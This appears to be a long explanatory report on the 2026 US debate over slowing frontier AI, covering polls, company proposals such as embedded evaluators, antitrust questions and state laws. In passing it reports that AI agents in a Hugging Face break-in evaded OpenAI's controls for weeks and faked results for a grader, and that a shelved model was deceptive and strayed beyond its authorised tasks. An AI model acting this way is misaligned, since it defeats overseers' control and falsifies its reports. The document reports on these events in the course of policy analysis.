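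### Whether the warning changed people's minds

Large majorities of Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI long before September. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions made caution sound attractive. But in May 2026, an *Economist*/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, which is higher than AP-NORC's figure from late September. The two pollsters used different panels, so the comparison does not show that people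 had become less worried, but it makes it unlikely that the events of September created the majority.

Public opinion of AI had also been worsening for some time. The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, Semafor reported. In June 2026, Pew found that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern about AI had kept rising, along with their worry about losing jobs.

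Only YouGov has tracked concern about AI ending humanity over a long period. From 2023 to September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. For the public as a whole, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility in late 2024.

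To isolate the effect of Coxon's warning, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question in the first week of September and again a week or two later. Quinnipiac's two readings on harm are six months apart. Gallup did its interviews in May and Pew in June, and the Annenberg centre finished its second survey of the year in July. The weekly *Economist*/YouGov poll is the best placed to provide the comparison, and YouGov wrote in its headline for the 18–21 September poll that concerns were "rising quickly". But a rise measured from the spring or summer would combine the effect of Coxon's warning with those of the break-in at Hugging Face and the arguments over data centres, and with a trend that was already under way.

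All the September polls also took place while the story was in the news. *Politico*'s interviews began the day after Amodei's essay on slowing development. Worry may have peaked that week and then faded, or it may have lasted. Pollsters could find out only by asking the same questions again months later.

Personal experience with AI may have mattered more than any single warning. In the YouGov poll on extinction threats, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make the danger easier to imagine. Age could also explain the gap, because younger adults tend to use AI more, and AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about its pace than people over 60.

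### Democrats and Republicans

In the spring of 2026, the parties still seemed to agree on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% of Americans, including majorities in every party, thought the government was doing too little about it. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the centre's account that the lack of polarisation was "particularly striking", given how divided Americans were on almost everything else.

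By the autumn there was a clear gap, but its size depended on the question.

| Question | When | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2026 | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 points |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | March 2026 | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 points |
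| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (*Politico*) | 13–15 September | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | Published 15 September | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 points |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (*Economist*/YouGov) | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 points |

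The groups are not quite the same, since *Politico* sorted people by their 2024 vote and one of the YouGov polls by ideology. Still, the parties differed least in their general mood and most on how serious the risks were and whether AI was moving too fast. This may be because Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown by mid-September, so a Republican who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast was in effect disagreeing with him, while one who told Public First that there was some risk was not, or was doing so less obviously. People answering the later polls also had more time to learn which side their party was on. The polls can't separate these two explanations.

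Trump's statements can't explain the whole gap, because part of it predates them. Pew conducted its survey in June, and YouGov's polls show that liberals became more worried than conservatives at some point after 2023.

Many Republicans were concerned too. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and in the *Politico* poll they were about as likely as Harris voters to call the outcome almost certain. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a smaller online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety over innovation as their priority for AI. This poll deserves less weight than the others because its published results name no sponsor and almost anyone will choose safety over something as abstract as "innovation".

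### What people wanted done

Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do about the pace of AI and offered four options. The most popular, at 47%, was to slow down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Public First's poll for *Politico* offered a starker choice. In it, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Support for stopping was 18 points higher than the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, most likely because Quinnipiac let people choose something between a stop and full speed, while people in the *Politico* poll had to pick a side or decline to answer. CBS News also found that most Americans wanted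 to slow AI development but not stop it.

Campaigners already had a higher figure from the previous autumn, when the polling company Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that nearly two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The institute itself supports a pause, but that may have affected the result less than the condition in the question did, because "until proven safe" sounds like a modest request to people who do not know how hard safety would be to prove.

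Trump voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, but that gap is too small to establish a lead because margins of error are larger for subgroups of a sample. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

Safety rules were far more popular than stopping AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Guardrails for AI were very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%. The question about standards was a weak test of support, however, because many people wanted slower development anyway. A harder test would have been to ask whether they would accept the standards if products became more expensive or Chinese companies took the lead.

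AP-NORC came closer to that test by asking how important various aims should be to the government. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, and about as many said the same of protecting US workers. About half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans gave more importance than Democrats to competing with China and to economic growth, and less to the environment. But respondents could rate every aim highly, whereas lawmakers would have to give up some aims to achieve others.

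Most Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. In the *Politico* poll, though, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

Distrust of business predated the September debate. In Gallup's survey that May, 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That was down from 31% a year earlier but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

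Most adults also disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI. AP-NORC found 67% disapproving and 31% approving. Ten days earlier, *Trump and AI* had found 52% disapproving and 19% approving, with 29% not sure. Approval and disapproval were both lower in the earlier poll largely because it let people say they were unsure, as 42% of Republicans did.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Worry about AI did not necessarily make it a voting priority. In *The Argument*'s June poll, Jain found that 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

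That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. They are roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, barely above the 6% of all voters who ranked AI highly. These figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

Jain's headline explanation is that these voters don't care, but some may have been answering loosely, as people do about alien invasions. Others may have believed their answers but seen nothing that their vote could change. AP-NORC's September results give some support to the second possibility. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better equipped to deal with AI. A voter who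 fears AI but trusts neither party on it has little reason to choose a candidate on that basis.

AI could also affect the votes of people who told pollsters that another issue mattered most. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November midterms. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices might well name the cost of living as the most important issue, and a voter like Theusch might say jobs.

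The 6% figure dates from June, three months before Coxon's resignation, so it can't show where AI ranked when people voted in November. It may well have risen after a week in which AI dominated the news. But the June poll is a reason not to treat the September polls as a forecast of how people would vote, because extinction fears were already common in June and counted for very little.

### Five surveys compared in November

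On 16 November, Roser published a comparison of five random-sample surveys about AI in general. They came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg centre, and Ipsos, which polled for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The results varied with the wording, as he had expected. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Gallup also offered a middle answer, and again only 9% were positive. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 34% chose more good.

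Roser was surprised that every survey still found more Americans negative than positive about AI. People with strong feelings were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

Together, the five surveys are the best evidence that the public's dislike of AI was real and did not depend on one pollster's choice of words. They are weaker evidence about September, because four of them finished before Coxon resigned. Only Ipsos, which interviewed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, was in the field afterwards. The questions measured a broad unease that already existed when the warning came, and none of them was about extinction. Most of the people who felt this unease had probably never heard of Coxon.

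## What did the heads of AI companies propose?

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow the growth of their models' abilities. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators and agree on common limits, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Several rivals endorsed the idea the same day, while other executives thought customers and existing law were enough to keep AI safe. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in and each held back a model, but the companies had not agreed to slow down together.

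### Amodei's three steps

Amodei called his plan "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

The outsiders would be embedded evaluators, a team such as METR's with ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during and after training. Access to training matters because faults often begin there. OpenAI traced part of the July break-in at Hugging Face to a training run that had rewarded cheating. Someone testing only the finished model might have missed this. Amodei committed Anthropic to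 this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier AI companies.

Amodei proposed what he called democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Evaluators could check whether the companies kept to such an agreement. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to wait three months before training a larger model, a team working inside both companies could tell whether either had started early. The companies could not check this themselves, because neither can see into the other's data centres. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

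Global coordination would include authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify their compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said he had China in mind and wanted the US to keep its export controls in the meantime. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

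### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

Amodei cited the recent acceleration of AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down now. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

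By 2026, researchers could study attacks that no model could have carried out in 2023, as Anthropic did when it reran the Mythos 5 attack. Amodei believed that researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical abilities.

He also wanted more time for the public to debate how society should use AI. It is harder to see why that had to wait until 2026. The open letter of March 2023 had asked for time to write shared safety rules and for governments to step in, and neither task required more capable models. Amodei himself complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, and he worried that the measures then under way were at least a year behind the technology. By that reasoning, three more years for debate and rule-making would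 have been useful.

He gave a partial answer in his June essay. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so lawmakers might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules in 2023, but a weaker one against setting up an agency then that could have written them later.

### From testing releases to limiting progress

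In the same June essay Amodei had asked for something more conventional. He wanted the US to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three risks

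The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four areas and guard against political favouritism. Either a government agency or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government could do the testing. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly and protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy and run them.

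David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, called this "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that companies would wait a long time for approval and that China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's worry about delays has some basis, since models go out of date within months and a new agency might struggle to hire enough qualified testers. Amodei's option of licensing private testers would help with staffing, although a company might then choose the most lenient one.

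The Hugging Face incident exposed a larger gap in the June plan weeks later. Most of the agents ran on an internal model, and a regulator that examined models only before release might not have examined it yet. Amodei's September plan also covered models in training, and by November he wanted a law that would let regulators block a company's internal training as well as its releases.

Anthropic had once gone further by committing on its own to pause training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It made that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, but dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics raised the decision again in November, when more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement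 calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Most of what Amodei proposed in September depended on other companies or governments, but in November he made a unilateral commitment. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic's leaders would decide when to stop, and the company has published no condition that outsiders could hold them to.

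### Who should make the rules?

On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Constantin reports that he promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said pacing had been a primary topic inside the company for weeks. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he had also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. In a *Fortune* interview dated 11 September and released the next day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. A company can delay a product more easily when it is not about to raise money from public investors. But Altman's firm promise was about evaluators, and he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down.

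Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI as capable as people is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Despite this agreement, they disagreed about who should be in charge. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In August, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia each contacted Trump to oppose it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026). They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would shape its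 rules and gain still more power. Trump did not go ahead with the proposal. Musk had helped defeat one of the few concrete proposals for overseeing the pace of AI development only weeks before he endorsed slowing it.

Zuckerberg argued that the market would discipline AI companies, because people will not use agents that do things they don't want and companies whose systems cause harm will face serious liability. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on safety and security. His argument is strongest when the person an agent harms is also the customer. The agents in July harmed Hugging Face, which had not bought anything from OpenAI for that test. Liability also covers outsiders, but only after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei feared.

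Huang said that safety and speed were not in conflict and that the industry needed no new laws. Nvidia sells the chips that most companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

The Canadian AI company Cohere wanted regulation but distrusted the people proposing it. It warned that a safety regime built around a few dominant companies could become "a cartel by any other name". Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, asked instead for mandatory transparency, independent tests suited to what each system can do, and assessors without conflicts of interest. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told Nolan that the leading companies should help inform policy, but should not set rules in private that keep others from releasing models at all. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face had made a similar argument after the July break-in.

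Cohere and Hugging Face compete or work with the leading companies and would benefit from rules that favour smaller developers. But their objection does not depend on their motives. A $10 million test, for example, would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep a small company out of the market, even if the test's designers cared only about safety.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each planned to release a better model every four months and then agreed to wait eight, their subscribers would pay the same price for slower improvement. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. A judge might weigh the benefits of an AI slowdown against its harms, but the companies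 could not count on that.

Safety is a weak defence for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable. Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" is uncomfortably similar to the society's argument. The government has also sued companies over holding back technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of agreeing to delay anti-pollution devices, and they settled.

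Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reported on 19 September that US competition specialists feared a collective slowdown would amount to an illegal agreement. Two days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to show an actual agreement, and executives who publicly endorse the same essay have not necessarily made one. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

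AI companies can already do a good deal within the law:

- Any company can slow down by itself for its own reasons.
- Competitors can warn one another about dangers, such as a flaw that lets agents out of a sandbox. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.
- They can do safety research together and write technical standards. Courts must weigh the benefits of such projects, and companies that notify the government in advance do not face triple damages.
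- They can lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

An agreement to test every model for its ability to escape a sandbox is ordinary safety work, while an agreement not to train anything larger before next July is a restriction on output. An agreement not to release any model until it passes the escape test is harder to classify, because it sets a standard but may delay products for months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this question to a group of contributors in November. One position it offered them was that no exemption is necessary, since existing law can already recognise "genuine, narrowly tailored" cooperation.

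An antitrust exemption would remove the uncertainty, but companies and commentators described exemptions of different scope. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could talk about safety without legal risk. Governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The narrow waiver might protect a meeting where companies compare how they monitor agents, while the broad exemption could protect a joint decision not to train a model above a certain size.

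A version with more supervision has a precedent. During the Covid pandemic, the federal government let medical suppliers coordinate production and distribution under a defence law, with officials present at their meetings. If AI companies met the same way, officials could stop a discussion of safety from turning into one about prices or customers.

A US exemption also would not apply in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. American companies that agreed to delay a model worldwide could still face an EU case.

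### Was the exemption a ruse?

Critics on the left and right distrusted the request. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree on limits. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

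The critics' best evidence is that companies do not need an antitrust exemption to share what they learn about alignment, admit evaluators or ask Congress for binding limits. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear.

Amodei replied that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful ones, and that Congress might act too late. He argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a reasonable answer to the problem of competition that Coxon and Marks had described. But it worries his critics, because an agreement that protects every member's market position would also appeal to a cartel.

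The terms of an exemption would therefore matter more than the motives of the people asking for it. An exemption that expired after a year, required officials at every meeting, and let smaller developers take part would be hard to use to shut out competitors. The accusation that the request is a ruse would be more convincing if the leading companies rejected those conditions or lost interest in binding laws once they had an exemption. In November, Amodei asked for a law limiting his own company, which is some evidence against the accusation.

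### Why should companies set their own pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, had a broader objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei was probably sincere and was right about the race to the bottom. But he thought Amodei put his commercial ambitions first, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He described the plan as a series of proposals that all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise whenever they got in its way.

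Karpf focused on the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply to work there, while matching the employees' pay would make evaluators dependent on people with a stake in the company. He thought the arrangement resembled Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Karpf also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who considered METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a meaningful check.

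Karpf was somewhat unfair to say that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, and in his September essay he asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR also showed that it will criticise a company that gives it access.

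But Karpf was right about enforcement. METR could publish that criticism but could not make Anthropic act on it. Even without legal power, evaluators are valuable because they can tell the public and lawmakers things they would not otherwise learn, but a company under pressure can ignore what evaluators find. A stronger sign that the arrangement works would be a company delaying a profitable model because evaluators found a serious problem.

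### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received employee-like access, and Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. This was an improvement on the terms for METR's review of the August risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic's other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. Six people can read only a small part of what a company of that size produces, so it matters a lot whether they can choose what to examine.

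OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Access within an agreed scope may not amount to the employee-like access that Altman had promised. METR now had people at both companies, which would help if the two ever agreed on a limit that someone had to check.

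On 29 September, between these announcements and the September essay, Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei later said that the accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord did not slow AI development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

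On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is among the best evidence that a company would give up a product for the sake of alignment. The loss to OpenAI was limited, however, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. On 17 November, two months after Amodei's essay, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in overall ability, behind Claude Fable 5.2 from Amodei's own company, Anthropic.

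On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps and published five principles for a law. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The remaining principle would bar models above certain levels of capability from training or use unless safety and security had kept up. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and did not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

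Anthropic took two separate measures, though some news reports that day mentioned only one. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Parekh adds that no particular incident prompted the training delay, and that Amodei called the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

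Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees from teams that improve models' capabilities to alignment and security work, and over 100 more were following, including several of the most senior. This may matter more than the delay, because it puts people on the work that the extra time is meant for.

"A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a fair measure of how far the delay might set Anthropic back. But the delay was small compared with his own goal of gaining at least a year, since six weeks is less than an eighth of that. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

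The proposed waiting period had the same problem of scale. Amodei suggested that the law initially set it at 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. During that time, it would not use a new frontier model to research how to make future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed that Anthropic would be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. He calculated that six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

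On the same assumption, the legal wait that Amodei proposed would gain far more:

6 × 60 = 360 days, and 6 × 90 = 540 days

That is about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he had wanted in September. Both calculations are generous, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited and might then catch up quickly. Häggström also thought six generations could be a gross overestimate. Much of Amodei's plan still depended on other companies also waiting, and Häggström criticised him for not adopting the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors would too.

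No such guarantee existed by early December. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day of the second essay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but did not announce a matching delay. Each company had made its own decisions about evaluators, training and releases, and the companies had not announced any common limit that METR or anyone else could check.

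## What did lawmakers in Congress and the states propose?

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI by early December 2026. But in the three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, its members moved from general calls for action to three detailed proposals, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. Until one becomes law, most binding safety duties on AI companies come from the states, above all California.

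### The law in September 2026

California's SB 53 was already in force when Coxon resigned, and New York's RAISE Act was due to follow in January.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of similarly large models with annual revenue above $500 million |
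| What they must disclose | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

An operation is a single calculation. A machine doing a billion billion of them every second would need about three years to reach the threshold, so only companies with very large data centres reach it. Both laws deal with catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

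SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, but it sets no safety standard. This approach grew partly out of the fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Afterwards, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just passes the revenue threshold.

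Illinois legislators went a step further in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). On 9 September Newsom signed two California laws that could help supply the auditors. SB 813 sets up a way to certify independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month he signed laws on children's online safety, data centres' energy and water use, and employers who rely solely on AI for firing decisions. California's legislature had finished its session in August, so none of the California laws was a response to Coxon.

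The federal government had no equivalent. An executive order that Trump signed in June provides for government review of frontier models before release, but only if the company agrees. In August, Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute so that companies would know what to expect (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Anthropic had lacked that clarity in June, when the White House banned its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the White House had to use export control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety.

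### The complaint against OpenAI

In mid-September a watchdog group complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had rejected a similar charge in February from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required at that level. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the framework required those protections only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

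The February dispute shows a weakness of the California approach. When a company writes the rules it must follow, whether it has broken the law can depend on a vague sentence in its framework, and the company is well placed to say what the sentence meant.

The duty to report incidents is also open to interpretation. Under both state laws, an incident usually counts only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents' faked results were apparently meant for an automatic grader. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require the company to report the state's most serious known AI incident. A prosecutor could answer that the agents had spent weeks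 getting around OpenAI's controls.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices about such questions will matter elsewhere because its law is a model for other governments. Florida tried a more direct approach in September, when it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

### What members of Congress said

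On 13 September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He said he had heard for years about an existential threat from AI and was unsure that all his colleagues had been listening. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

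Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", Common Dreams reported on 16 September. He asked for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Both senators named measures Congress could enact, but neither said in their statements what a model would have to do to pass a test.

Some Republicans also wanted rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a bill the two senators had introduced a year earlier. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

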